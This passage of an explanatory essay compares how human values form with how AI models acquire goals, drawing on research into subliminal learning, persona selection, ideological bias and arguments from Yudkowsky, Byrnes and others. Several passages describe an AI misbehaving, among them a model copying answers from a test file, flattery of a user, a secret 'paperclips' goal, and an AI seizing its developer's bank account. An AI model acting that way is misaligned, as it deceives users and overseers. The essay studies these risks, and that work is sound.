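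Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, later found the effect in two families of openly available models, Qwen and Gemma, but not in Llama 3.1. The effect also depended heavily on the instructions placed before a question. In one test, a Qwen student trained by a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standard instructions as in training. Without those instructions, it mentioned wolves in 12.9% of its answers, not far above the 8.9% for an untrained student.

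Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was a by-product of LoRA, a low-compute training method that restricts how a model's weights can change. Feng and colleagues disagree. They tuned the training speed separately for each setting and found that tighter restrictions of several kinds strengthened the effect. With about 25,800 lists of numbers from a cat-loving teacher, a student named the cat 87% of the time under the tightest version of LoRA and 3% of the time when training could change every weight freely. With far more lists, unrestricted training also passed on the preference. LoRA therefore makes the effect easier to produce but does not cause it.

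Subliminal learning also depends only partly on a shared base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small base models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training text, or both. They counted how often a student came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student did. The comparison students had all learned from unbiased teachers.

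| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Runs that beat every comparison | Typical rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The last column gives the median among the successful runs only. Preferences even passed between models with different architectures, though again weakly. In OLMo, a second family of models, using the same model as teacher and student helped, but sharing only the starting weights gave no clear advantage. Pairs built on the same model had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from its lists of numbers.

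Tang and colleagues worked mostly with very small models and preferences about animals, and some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after so much training that the students' writing got worse. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether a teacher could pass on something like a final value. They do suggest that, in two copies of one model, the same hidden connections often link a preference to apparently unrelated behaviour. As far as anyone knows, an identical twin does not pick up the other's preferences by copying unrelated behaviour, such as her choice of lottery numbers.

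Two models from one base can still have different values. The teacher preferred owls because researchers had given it a short instruction, and the student had no special preference for them until it trained on the teacher's numbers. A shared base makes it easier for one model to influence another, which matters because developers increasingly use models to write and select training data for other models.

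### Which way the comparison errs

Both neighbours give some weight to children's health and to fairness. If shared genes are part of the reason, an AI model without those genes might give one of them no weight at all, so people's values may differ more from an AI model's than from each other's. Differences among people can't be used to estimate how much more, because a model may acquire some human concerns from the human writing it is trained on.

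In comparisons between two AI models, the error may go the other way. If both come from one base model, they start post-training with more in common than even identical twins have, so the range of human values may overstate how far apart they will end up. Models from separate developers usually share neither a base model nor starting weights, so any similarity in their values has to come mainly from their training data and how people train them.

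## How does growing up differ from training on human data?

Besides sharing genes, identical twins who grow up together both have bodies that can be hurt, are fed by adults, and learn their first language from the people around them. A language model learns from records of human lives but has not lived a human life itself.

### A childhood and a training run

The neighbour who votes for the congestion charge was hungry, cold and frightened long before she knew any words, and she depended on particular adults to feed, warm and comfort her. Later she had friends who could refuse to play with her if she cheated. She learned what "unfair" means partly by losing her turn on a swing, so unfairness mattered to her before she could define the word. Most of the people she met as a small child spoke the same language and had similar ideas about how children should behave. Her values and her understanding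 developed together, and what she wanted affected what she learned.

A base model learns from text by assigning probabilities to what might come next in a passage, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual continuation more likely. The procedure is the same whether the passage describes a kindness or a murder. The text comes from many cultures, so the model learns to predict both a sermon against divorce and a guide to getting one. Developers later train the model for one role, that of an assistant, by reinforcing some of its answers to users and discouraging others.

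Language models also train on far more language than a child hears. A child who heard 20,000 words every day until the age of 18 would hear about 131 million. A training set of a trillion words, which would be small for a leading model today, contains about 7,600 times as many. But the child gets more from each word, because it usually comes with a face and a tone of voice, and sometimes with a physical experience such as touching something hot.

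### What a shared culture hides

Changing attitudes to obedience are one reason to think that culture strongly affects people's values. Surveys show that within about forty years, Australians came to value obedience in children much less and Pakistanis much more. Genes don't change that quickly across a whole country, so something in people's surroundings must have changed. The surveys can't show whether the cause was parents, schools, laws or incomes.

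This is compatible with twin studies, which usually attribute little of the variation in values to the environment that twins share, because those studies compare homes within one population. If every family in a country teaches its children to obey their elders, the lesson adds nothing to the differences between families. Its effect would appear only in a comparison with a country where families teach something else.

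The same problem affects comparisons between AI models. If all the leading models learn from much the same human writing, comparing them won't reveal how much that writing contributes to their values.

### Reading about care

One objection to the analogy is that AI models lack the experiences through which people come to care about one another. No one has comforted a language model when it was frightened, and it has never missed a friend. It learns that people miss their friends because knowing this helps it predict what they write. The swindler knows the same thing about the widow without caring about her. If people's concern for others depends on having needed others, a model could know everything the two neighbours know and still have no reason to mind if a child can't breathe.

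However, learning to write as people do isn't quite the same as learning facts about them. A model that predicts a letter of condolence well can also write one, and that letter is an attempt to console someone. There may or may not be any concern behind it, but the model has at least learned to do what a concerned person would do. The swindler can do this too, but he has a separate motive, money, and it isn't obvious that a base model has anything comparable.

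The training data of rival models plausibly overlaps much more than the experiences of two people do, though developers disclose too little for outsiders to measure the overlap. Two models can train on the same encyclopedia article word for word, whereas even neighbours who went to the same school will have had different parents, friends and illnesses. If the overlap between models is that large, the range of values among people may be a poor guide to the range among models.

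### Would alien values need an alien culture?

Byrnes has debated a related question with another writer on AI and the brain. His opponent used "values" to mean long-term goals, such as getting rich, saving the world or doing God's work. The opponent argued that people learn such goals from their culture, so an AI system that learned from the same culture would probably end up with goals within the wide human range. On this view, a system would have truly alien values only if it learned from an entire alien history.

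The opponent also thought that innate drives explain little of what people do. Hunger and thirst go away once a person has eaten and drunk, so they can't account for years spent learning the violin. He proposed that the brain mostly runs on curiosity and "empowerment", a drive to have influence over what happens next. Empowerment has a mathematical definition based on mutual information,

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

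where H(S′) is the uncertainty about the next state of the world and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action A is known. Suppose a baby shakes a rattle half the time, and it makes a noise only when shaken. Someone who doesn't know what the baby is doing has one bit of uncertainty about whether there will be a noise, and someone who knows has none, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the rattle is broken and always silent, it is 0. A learner that seeks empowerment will therefore prefer the working rattle. The opponent thought that the same drive later leads people to want money and status, which give them influence over other people.

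Byrnes doubted that curiosity would lead a learner to pay attention to people. A purely curious system might study the colours of pebbles forever, so he thought human babies need an innate tendency to attend to voices. His opponent replied that babies would learn speech without a special drive because they hear it all day.

Byrnes's main counterexample was a developer, Alice, who builds an AI system and rewards it for satisfying its curiosity and for increasing her bank balance. No human is born with the goal of increasing Alice's bank balance. The system could read everything people have written about honour and generosity and still have that as its only goal. Byrnes also argued that moral reasoning draws on feelings such as sympathy and anger at injustice, which people like the swindler may lack.

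His opponent agreed that Alice's system would be disastrous once it became more capable than her, because its best strategy would be to take control of the account. But he thought it would be very hard to make a powerful system care reliably about any specific thing, whether bank balances, paperclips or human welfare. He expected most failed attempts to produce systems that simply sought power.

With this reply, the argument from culture becomes much less reassuring. Both men thought that empathy has some innate basis and that a competent AI system could lack it. Humans seek power too, so a system could have goals that people would recognise and still be very dangerous. Their disagreement was also partly about the word "values". Culture may supply most of the goals a person could adopt, but Byrnes was mainly concerned with what makes a person adopt one goal over another.

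They were discussing hypothetical systems that learn through rewards roughly as a brain might. Language models fit the opponent's picture better in one respect, because they absorb human culture before developers reward them for anything beyond predicting text. But that culture includes both Florence Nightingale and Al Capone, so absorbing it doesn't determine which of them a model will resemble.

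### Concepts that match until conditions change

A model that learns from human writing will probably learn concepts of right and wrong, but they may not be quite the same as ours. The essay *convergent abstraction hypothesis* compares concepts to the shapes of animals. Sharks and dolphins look alike despite having different ancestors, because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid hunt in the same water but look very different, partly because they never had a backbone. Likewise, different learners may arrive at similar concepts when they have similar data, tasks and limits on computation, but not when those conditions differ.

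Some of these conditions are nearly universal. A full physical description of an apple would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but treating the apple as one object often reduces this to a handful, such as its position and momentum. Almost any learner benefits from this simplification. According to the essay, it is therefore likely that even aliens would have a concept of solid objects, but that they would share concepts such as chairs, money and promises mainly if they had studied Earth or trained on human data.

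The natural abstraction hypothesis is the stronger claim that shared concepts come from the structure of the world itself. Some readers found the difference unclear. One thought that pressure to predict well and use resources efficiently should be enough to produce shared concepts, and that the hypothesis would be weaker and less interesting if learners had to share more than that.

The essay's main example is image classifiers, networks that label pictures. An ordinary classifier usually labels photographs the way people do. But someone can search for a tiny change to the pixels in a photograph of an apple that makes the classifier confidently label it a toaster, while a person sees only an apple with some faint noise. So the classifier's concept of an apple differs from ours, even though the two usually agree on natural photographs.

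According to the essay, Fort and colleagues reduced this problem by giving classifiers several copies of each picture at different resolutions and requiring consistent labels. Fooling these classifiers took changes that made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, an attack added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, it made the elephant green and gave it spikes. The classifiers still learned from internet images, but the change in design gave them concepts much closer to human ones.

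The author worries that goodness may be like the apple. Some people think Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model, has learned a fairly general concept of good. If most capable learners would arrive at the same concept, it would be safer to hand important decisions to such models. But if the concept matches ours only under current conditions, it might fail when people rely on it heavily. A model might agree with most people about the fairness of every congestion charge a city has ever proposed, then design a "perfectly fair" city nobody would want to live in. The author doesn't know which is true.

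One reader suggested that moral instincts evolved because humans are intelligent social animals who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Concepts of goodness would then converge across human cultures, but intelligent insects that lived in colonies might have a very different concept. Another reader asked whether we should also expect language models to differ from us, since they never lived in such groups. Learning the human concept does help them predict what people will write. But the classifier also learned to predict which pictures people would call apples, and that wasn't enough for it to learn the human concept of an apple.

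### Many characters in one model

Human writing contains so many conflicting values that it is hard to see how one model could get a consistent character from it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an answer, which is that a model first learns to produce many personas, or consistent characters with their own apparent values, because the first stage of training requires it to predict text. In one example, a base model helped to complete a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he writes a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a model needs some account of what both characters know and want.

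Post-training then favours and refines one persona, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. They think the Assistant's traits explain much of a chatbot's behaviour and often come from characters in the training text. Claude models sometimes talk as though they were human. They have referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology", and one that ran a vending-machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are a common example in writing about dangerous AI.

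Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from models' internal activity, where researchers found a direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent humans who resemble assistants. But Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

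Unlike a language model, the neighbour didn't first learn to be thousands of different people and then get rewarded for being one of them. She can imagine what a murderer would say, and an actor can play one every night, but both still have their own memories, bodies and attachments when they stop. A base model may have no character of its own to return to when it stops imitating someone.

Growing up has something in common with training, because people also form an idea of who they are from their past behaviour and other people's reactions. Marks and colleagues compare some kinds of training to bringing up a child. A child who gets praise for bullying may become a bully, while a child who gets praise for playing a bully in the school play may become a good actor. They argue that training a model to give a certain answer similarly makes the Assistant more like a character who would give that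 answer in that situation. Later experiments have tested this by altering a model's persona.

It is unclear whether the Assistant is the only source of a model's goals. On one view, the underlying model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, it is more like an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own reasons.

In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant the model would solve a probability problem about dice, and tails meant it would write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be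 writing. This could be a sign of goals outside the Assistant persona, or the Assistant's preferences may have spilled over into the user's words. Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle which explanation is right.

Text about earlier chatbots also enters the training data of later ones. Marks and colleagues think this may gradually build a concept of an AI assistant that later models can draw on. Byrnes's opponent thought that alien values would require an alien culture. Models might eventually have something like one if they come to learn mostly from other models' writing.

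### The influence of developers and languages

If post-training favours one persona, models trained on similar text could still differ because their developers want different things. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for such differences in 19 models from several parts of the world. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported. For example, they asked a model about Edward Snowden, who leaked information about American surveillance. In a new conversation, they showed the model its description and asked how positively the writer seemed to view him, on a five-point scale.

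On average, American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models were more favourable towards various Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini rated people associated with equality and sustainability more favourably than xAI's Grok did, while Grok was more favourable towards people associated with national sovereignty and central authority.

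The language of the question also affected the models' answers. When models answered in Russian, they were relatively more favourable towards figures with negative views of the European Union, which Buyl and colleagues interpreted as part of a critical perspective on the West. People who speak two languages may also express themselves differently in each, but we would not expect the neighbour's vote to depend on whether her ballot was in English or French.

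These results don't show that the models have different final values. Two descriptions of a politician can stress different facts, and each model rated its own description, so some of the differences may come from models using the rating scale differently. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Tijl De Bie, as saying that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", though he thinks they could still matter because so many people will use the models.

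Researchers can compare an assistant with its base model, but they can't compare a person with a copy of herself from before her upbringing. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven fairly small assistants with their base models, three from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. In a typical question, a country shoots down another country's military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the model has to choose which country acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and also asked which acted less justifiably, so that a model couldn't appear biased just because it favoured the first answer.

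They measured bias as the logarithm of the odds of siding with China, so 0 means no preference. The base model of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, not significantly different from 0. The assistant scored 2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. It also sided with an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland, so it wasn't only repeating training text about China's actions.

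In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model towards the developer's side. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight, so this isn't strong evidence of a general pattern. Qwen was also the only Chinese assistant that ended up clearly favouring China. The French model, Mistral, favoured France only when the questions were in French, and its scores are less reliable because it often gave little probability to either permitted answer.

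Bladon and Bent conclude that these preferences originate in post-training, but they acknowledge that a base model might have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal. A base model that can write as either a Chinese diplomat or an American one may look neutral because the question doesn't specify which of them should answer. In that case, post-training would have selected among characters the model had already learned from its training text. The experiment also can't show whether Alibaba intended the model to favour China or whether this was a side effect of training it to be helpful.

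## How did selection shape human drives, and how does training shape an AI's goals?

Whether or not Alibaba meant Qwen to favour China, training can leave a model with preferences that nobody chose. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave descendants, yet few people today try to have as many as they can.

### From reproduction to a sweet tooth

Natural selection acts on genes. Suppose one person in 10,000 carries a gene variant that makes parents slightly more attentive, and carriers leave 1% more descendants than other people. The odds that a person carries the variant grow by about 1% each generation. After 1,000 generations, or roughly 25,000 years, the odds have grown about 21,000-fold, and two-thirds of people carry it.

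Such genes work by building brains with certain drives, and the drives shape what people learn. A toddler who likes sweet things learns which cupboard holds the biscuits, though no gene specifies where they are. The neighbour who votes for the congestion charge may have inherited a tendency to respond to children in distress, but she had to learn what asthma is and how traffic causes it before that tendency could affect her vote.

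Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats this history as a warning in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. Selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes they passed on through children and other relatives. But it gave people drives that used to lead to children, such as a desire for sex, rather than the goal of maximising their genetic fitness.

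In Yudkowsky's account, people's drives still served reproduction when farming began, about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human abilities. Contraception and other modern technology then arrived quickly and let people satisfy those drives without having children. He expects an AI system's good behaviour to fail in a similar way, after a fast gain in ability changes at once many of the conditions that behaviour depended on.

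Byrnes's account of the brain suggests why genes didn't just make people want descendants. If the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, genes can't easily attach a reward to one specific concept. Byrnes compares genes to the code that trains an image classifier from a random start. No edit to that code would make the finished network confused about the tyres of one model of car and nothing else. He argues on this basis that social status can't be an innate goal, and the argument seems to apply equally well to the number of one's descendants. Genes can more easily reward sweetness, because the tongue detects it without any concept of sugar.

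A desire for descendants would also have been of little use to a small child. She can't work out how eating a berry will affect how many grandchildren she will have, but she can tell that it tastes good.

### Why selection leaves people different

Selection can keep people's personalities different, even though it might be expected to make them alike by favouring the most successful genes. *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited* (Penke and Jokela, 2016) explains that the evidence for most personality traits fits balancing selection, which keeps several versions of a trait in the population because none of them is best everywhere or always. Selection doesn't seem to ignore these traits or steadily push them in one direction.

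Selection can keep both bold and cautious people in a population if boldness is an advantage only while it is uncommon. Suppose a cautious person leaves 6 descendants on average over several generations, and a bold person leaves 10 − 8p, where p is the fraction of people who are bold. When a quarter of people are bold, each bold person leaves 8 descendants and boldness spreads. When three-quarters are bold, they get in one another's way, each leaves 4, and boldness becomes rarer. The population stabilizes when half of people are bold, because both types then leave 6 descendants.

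Penke and Jokela think personalities probably stay varied partly because people tend to find or create surroundings that suit them. A bold woman might go to sea while her cautious sister keeps the accounts, and both might do well.

The evidence is indirect, however. Penke, Denissen and Miller proposed an evolutionary account of personality in 2007, and Bates objected in *Out of the Armchair* (2007) that they were reasoning from theory instead of data and overstating the constraints on evolution. He thought comparing genetic maps across species could reveal our evolutionary history more directly. Applying findings about boldness to values also requires a further inference. But if balancing selection maintains differences in how strongly people feel fear or affection, it probably contributes to differences in what they come to care about.

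### What each stage of training rewards

A language model's training begins with text prediction, where the penalty depends on the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next:

loss = −log₂ p(actual word).

If the model gives the actual next word a probability of 0.5, the loss is 1 bit. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is only 0.15 bits. Training to reduce this loss rewards accurate prediction, even when the next word is part of a lie.

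Developers then train the model on preferences. In a common method, raters compare two answers to the same request, and a second network learns to give each answer a score, r, such that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. Training then makes the model more likely to give high-scoring answers. The raters may be people or other AI models following written principles.

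This stage rewards what raters prefer, which is not always what helps the user. Yudkowsky points out in the MIRI list that people make systematic errors when they judge answers. If raters tend to trust a confident tone, a model can score higher by giving a confident answer about asthma rates than by reporting that the studies disagree. More ratings won't fix this, because the raters will keep making the same mistake.

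Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers, and reward the model for passing the check. Suppose a model makes ten attempts to write a program that sorts lists of numbers. Two attempts sort the lists properly, seven fail, and one finds the expected answers in the test file and copies them. Each pass scores 1 and each failure 0, so the average is 0.3. One common method makes the model more or less likely to repeat each attempt according to its score minus the average. The attempt that copied the answers gets 0.7, the same as the two that sorted the lists.

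The score doesn't determine what the model learns from this. The model might learn a trick for one kind of test, or it might become more inclined to exploit any weakness in how people check its work. The persona account from the previous section suggests that the result may depend on what sort of character would cheat in that situation. It may therefore depend on whether the model's instructions made copying look like cheating.

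The table compares these stages with the processes that shape people. The AI entries describe common practice, and the periods are approximate.

| Process | What is selected | Signal | Period | Does anyone inspect and correct the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Surviving descendants | Thousands of generations | No |
| Learning within a life | Habits, beliefs and desires in one brain | Innate rewards, failed predictions, other people's reactions | Decades | Yes, but parents, friends and courts see only conduct |
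| Text prediction | Network weights | Probability given to the actual next word | Weeks to months | Developers track errors and test the finished model |
| Training on preferences | Changes to those weights | Choices between answers | Days to weeks | Raters judge samples, and developers can change the instructions |
| Training on checkable tasks | Changes to those weights | Passing an automatic check | Days to months | Developers read some attempts and can repair faulty checks |

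Probably the most hopeful difference between AI training and natural selection is that developers can inspect a model and correct it. When contraception separated sex from reproduction, nobody was there to redesign human drives. A developer who finds a model copying answers from test files can hide the files and train it again, or abandon the model.

But inspection has limits. A model that cares about users and one that only wants to seem caring may give identical answers, and developers reward models for their answers. Yudkowsky says that if developers train a model against a detector of bad thoughts, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems work at a pace and scale that make them very hard to supervise, and that the social norms and institutions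 that restrain people don't yet restrain AI.

### Wrong beliefs fail, but wrong goals may not

Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to expect problems with an AI's goals. An agent with a false belief about the world will eventually make a wrong prediction ("reality hits back", as he puts it), and training corrects the belief. Questions about the world have roughly one set of right answers, so different learners tend to arrive at it. But many different goals can fit the same training record, and nothing in the world shows that any of them is mistaken.

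Suppose one model's goal is to help users and another's is to win their approval. In training, users always approve of the helpful answer, so both models give it and earn the same reward. After release, a user asks for an opinion on his hopeless business plan. The first model tells him it will fail, and the second tells him it is brilliant. If both models correctly predict that the business will go bankrupt within a year, more knowledge of business won't make them give the same opinion.

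Many different goals can fit the same training record. If training never covers twenty kinds of situation, and a goal could favour either of two actions in each, then 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million, fit the record equally well. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. He also thinks that being capable has a fairly simple core, which training is likely to find, but that wanting what people want has no equally simple core.

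The contrast between beliefs and goals is real but less sharp than this suggests. Beliefs can also fit the same record and differ elsewhere, as Galileo's and the Pope's did until the phases of Venus distinguished them. The important difference is where the correcting evidence comes from. Anyone with a telescope could observe Venus, but no observation of the world would show that helping users is a better goal than pleasing them. A developer who prefers helping has to think of a case where the two goals call for different answers, put it into training and reward the right answer. Each such case halves the number of combinations in the example, so twenty well-chosen cases would leave only one. Real situations don't come in a fixed list, and developers won't think of all of them.

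Training may also favor some of the remaining goals over others. Networks tend towards simple solutions, and if the same is true of their goals, "help the user" might be more likely than "help the user except on Tuesdays". This would narrow the range of likely goals, but it wouldn't rule out "get a high score", which is also simple.

Carlsmith asks which part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to people. Soares has predicted that the first AI minds will be a mess of interconnected parts with no clearly separate goal, and that their eventual behaviour will depend on how they resolve their inner conflicts. Carlsmith thinks this describes human minds fairly well. Two sisters who value both loyalty and honesty may still disagree, after years of thought, about which matters more, even if neither has made a false prediction.

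Carlsmith accepts that people have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which AI models lack, but he objects that nobody has shown these similarities are enough to keep people's values from diverging as they reflect. This helps support the comparison between people and AI models, because the same lack of correction could explain disagreement in both. Anyone who expects AI values to diverge also has to explain why human values haven't diverged further. Shared drives are a plausible explanation, and AI models don't inherit them.

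### Would competition favour some goals?

Competition might correct an AI's goals even if training doesn't. The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant system devoted to making paperclips is possible, but denies that AI development is likely to produce one. It argues that among agents that improve themselves and compete in complex environments, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open will tend to win.

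The main argument is that a system whose goal is to make paperclips is at a disadvantage against one whose goal is simply to become more capable. The first system has to preserve its goal while its understanding of physics changes completely, and keep working out what counts as a paperclip under the new physics. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more capable but less committed to paperclips. The second system doesn't have to do any of this.

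The outcome depends heavily on how much the extra work slows the paperclip-maker's growth. Suppose the rival grows by 10% in each round of competition and the paperclip-maker grows by 9.8%. After 100 rounds the paperclip-maker is only about 17% smaller than the rival, and it takes about 380 rounds to fall to half the rival's size. If one system takes control before then, the difference in growth may never matter.

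The essay calls this possibility the crux. It argues that a system with no rivals would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its own descendants and prepare for threats it can't foresee. In the discussion that followed, the author pointed out that past empires dominated their worlds and still stagnated and broke up. A critic suspected that keeping power might not be so hard, since the largest organisations have come to control a growing share of the Earth's resources. Either way, such a system might value intelligence merely as a means of making paperclips.

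The essay also uses people as evidence. Our ancestors' curiosity about the next valley became an interest in the early universe, and their desire for status somehow led to rockets and category theory. If intelligence changed those drives so much, it argues, we shouldn't expect a far more intelligent system to stay fixed on paperclips. This is good evidence that goals can broaden as understanding grows, but weaker evidence that they broaden in one direction, because people have also used their intelligence for less admirable ends, such as building casinos.

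One reader doubted that new understanding changes goals so easily, since physics students don't usually lose their taste in art when they learn quantum mechanics. Another replied that it depends on the belief, because losing faith in an all-powerful God can change a person's values a great deal. The man who wanted to please his grandmother's ghost is a similar case, since his goal depended on the ghost being real. A change in understanding seems to disturb a goal mainly when it shows that the thing the goal was about doesn't exist, so an AI that wants to make paperclips probably wouldn't lose that goal by learning better physics.

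Other readers questioned whether competition favours intelligence. Ants are very successful without much of it, and AI systems that copied themselves using few resources and varied quickly might beat slower, cleverer ones. Thinking also uses energy, so selection should remove any intelligence whose benefits don't justify the energy it uses. In the worst case, the winners would be simple machines that spread through space and consume whatever they find. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt.

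Several critics thought the essay had misunderstood the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people who defend the modest claim that intelligence can go with almost any goal, and then write as if they had shown that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated in practice. The essay attacks this second claim, and it has a fair point, because some goals will surely be more common than others if competition shapes AI systems.

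The common goals aren't necessarily good ones. The essay says that competition won't lead to human morality. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and advanced AI, opens with a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that natural selection will favour systems that put their own survival first unless people program them correctly. Competition could therefore make AI goals more alike while moving them further from ours.

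For now, AI models survive when developers keep them and customers use them, not when they outfight other models. This is closer to dog breeding than to selection in the wild. It favours models that people like, which are not always the models that serve people best.

### Evolution or a single life?

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution because evolution is the only case Yudkowsky knows of in which an optimisation process produced a general intelligence. Humans didn't adopt the goal that evolution had optimised for, and Yudkowsky thinks it reckless to dismiss this on the grounds that AI training works differently.

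Some people also use evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system suddenly becomes much more capable while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope (2023) rejected this use of evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The essay won a $50,000 first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

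Pope starts from the fact that evolution keeps very little of what animals learn. A fox spends years learning where rabbits hide, and the knowledge dies with it. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and they change slowly. People can teach their children, so each generation can begin with much of what earlier ones discovered. Removing this unusual loss of knowledge could explain the sudden rise in human abilities. AI training doesn't have the same loss to remove, since each adjustment to a network's weights builds on the earlier ones.

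One critic found this misleading about evolutionary history. Some animals learn from one another, as young chimpanzees do when they watch adults use tools, so the contrast with people is partly one of degree. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that even if we can fully explain one development in human history, it doesn't follow that we can learn nothing about AI from evolution. By that standard, people would have to give up most comparisons between cases.

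Pope's argument is also mainly about how fast abilities grow. He could be right that AI systems won't make a sudden leap, but that wouldn't change the fact that people use contraception. Pope and Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, have also argued that we should look at how people form values within their own lives, and this argument is more relevant to the question of goals.

AI training works more like a child learning from experience than like a species evolving. Evolution changes the genes that build a brain, but it can't directly adjust what that brain has learned. Training directly adjusts the connections that produce a model's answers, and does so a huge number of times.

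Learning within a lifetime also provides far more evidence than evolution does about how values form. Evolution produced one human species, but billions of people have formed values, and they vary widely in how much they care about others, including those with less power. If we knew exactly why some people come to care about animals, we might be able to make AI models care about people. It wouldn't matter that no person is superintelligent. The principles that keep birds in the air also work for cargo planes, even though no bird can lift a ton.

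However, the comparison with a single life is only partly reassuring, because people don't come to want exactly what rewarded them. A boy whose parents praise him for good marks might come to love learning, or he might come to love praise and start cheating. The model that wanted to help and the model that wanted to please differ in the same way. The comparison is also limited, as twin studies are, because everyone we can study already has human drives.

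Evolution shows that strong selection for one result can produce an agent that wants something else, but individual human lives show that values can be fairly predictable when the learner starts with suitable drives. Neither comparison shows how often language models will end up with the goals their developers intended.

Byrnes works on a hypothetical kind of AI that learns as the brain does. He compares training such an AI to a person growing up, with innate drives as the person's reward function. Evolution produced that reward function, but programmers would have to write the AI's, and he considers this by far their best chance to influence the AI's goals.

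Byrnes has spent years trying to work out which innate rewards make people care about one another, and has concentrated on two. The first, which he calls sympathy reward, makes other people's pleasure feel good and their suffering feel bad. The second, approval reward, makes it feel good when other people think well of us. Byrnes thinks approval reward also develops into pride and a sense of principle, so that someone may do what she thinks is right even when she expects everyone to scorn her.

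Copying only sympathy reward or only approval reward into an AI could be disastrous. A powerful system with sympathy reward alone might strap everyone to tables and keep them blissful on heroin. Approval reward pushes against this, because a person who takes pride in being decent usually respects what others want. But Byrnes finds it hard to predict what the two would do together in a system that lacks a human body and doesn't grow up in a human culture at human speed. The system might care as little about people as people care about bacteria, or it might care so much about teddy bears that it spends resources people need on them. He thinks a world with such systems would probably end in human extinction, and he sees his work as a search for somewhat less hopeless plans.

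### More varied than people, or less?

Some features of training could make AI goals more varied than human ones. Selection gave all people much the same drives because they all had to survive, find partners and raise children. Developers can reward anything they can score, including profit, clicks or wins in a war game, and two developers may choose rewards that have nothing in common. A model also doesn't have to get hungry or want friends, so no shared drives of this kind limit the goals that training leaves open. A model's circumstances can also change as much within months as people's did over thousands of years, which gives hidden differences in goals more chances to appear.

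Other features of training tend to make AI models' goals more alike than people's. Balancing selection keeps both bold and cautious people in a population, while developers try to keep only one character. They then run a huge number of copies of it, so two neighbours can consult the same assistant. Rival companies also want much the same things from their models, because customers everywhere prefer an assistant that is helpful, polite and unlikely to cause a scandal, and they can copy one another's training methods. Deliberate selection for a particular character works quite well in dogs, which are mostly friendly even to people and in places that no breeder ever tested.

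Dog breeders started with animals that already had social drives, and they didn't have to worry that a dog was only pretending to be friendly until it gained power over them. Developers can select for helpfulness only as it appears in the situations they test. We should therefore expect AI models to differ from one another less than people do in ordinary conversations, but they may differ more when they face choices unlike anything in training, especially if they have gained enough power that nobody can correct them.

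## Do AI models with similar knowledge end up with similar values?

Developers' methods may make AI models more alike in ordinary conversation than people are, but so far this is only an expectation. To test it, researchers need a way to tell what a model values.

### What would count as a model's values?

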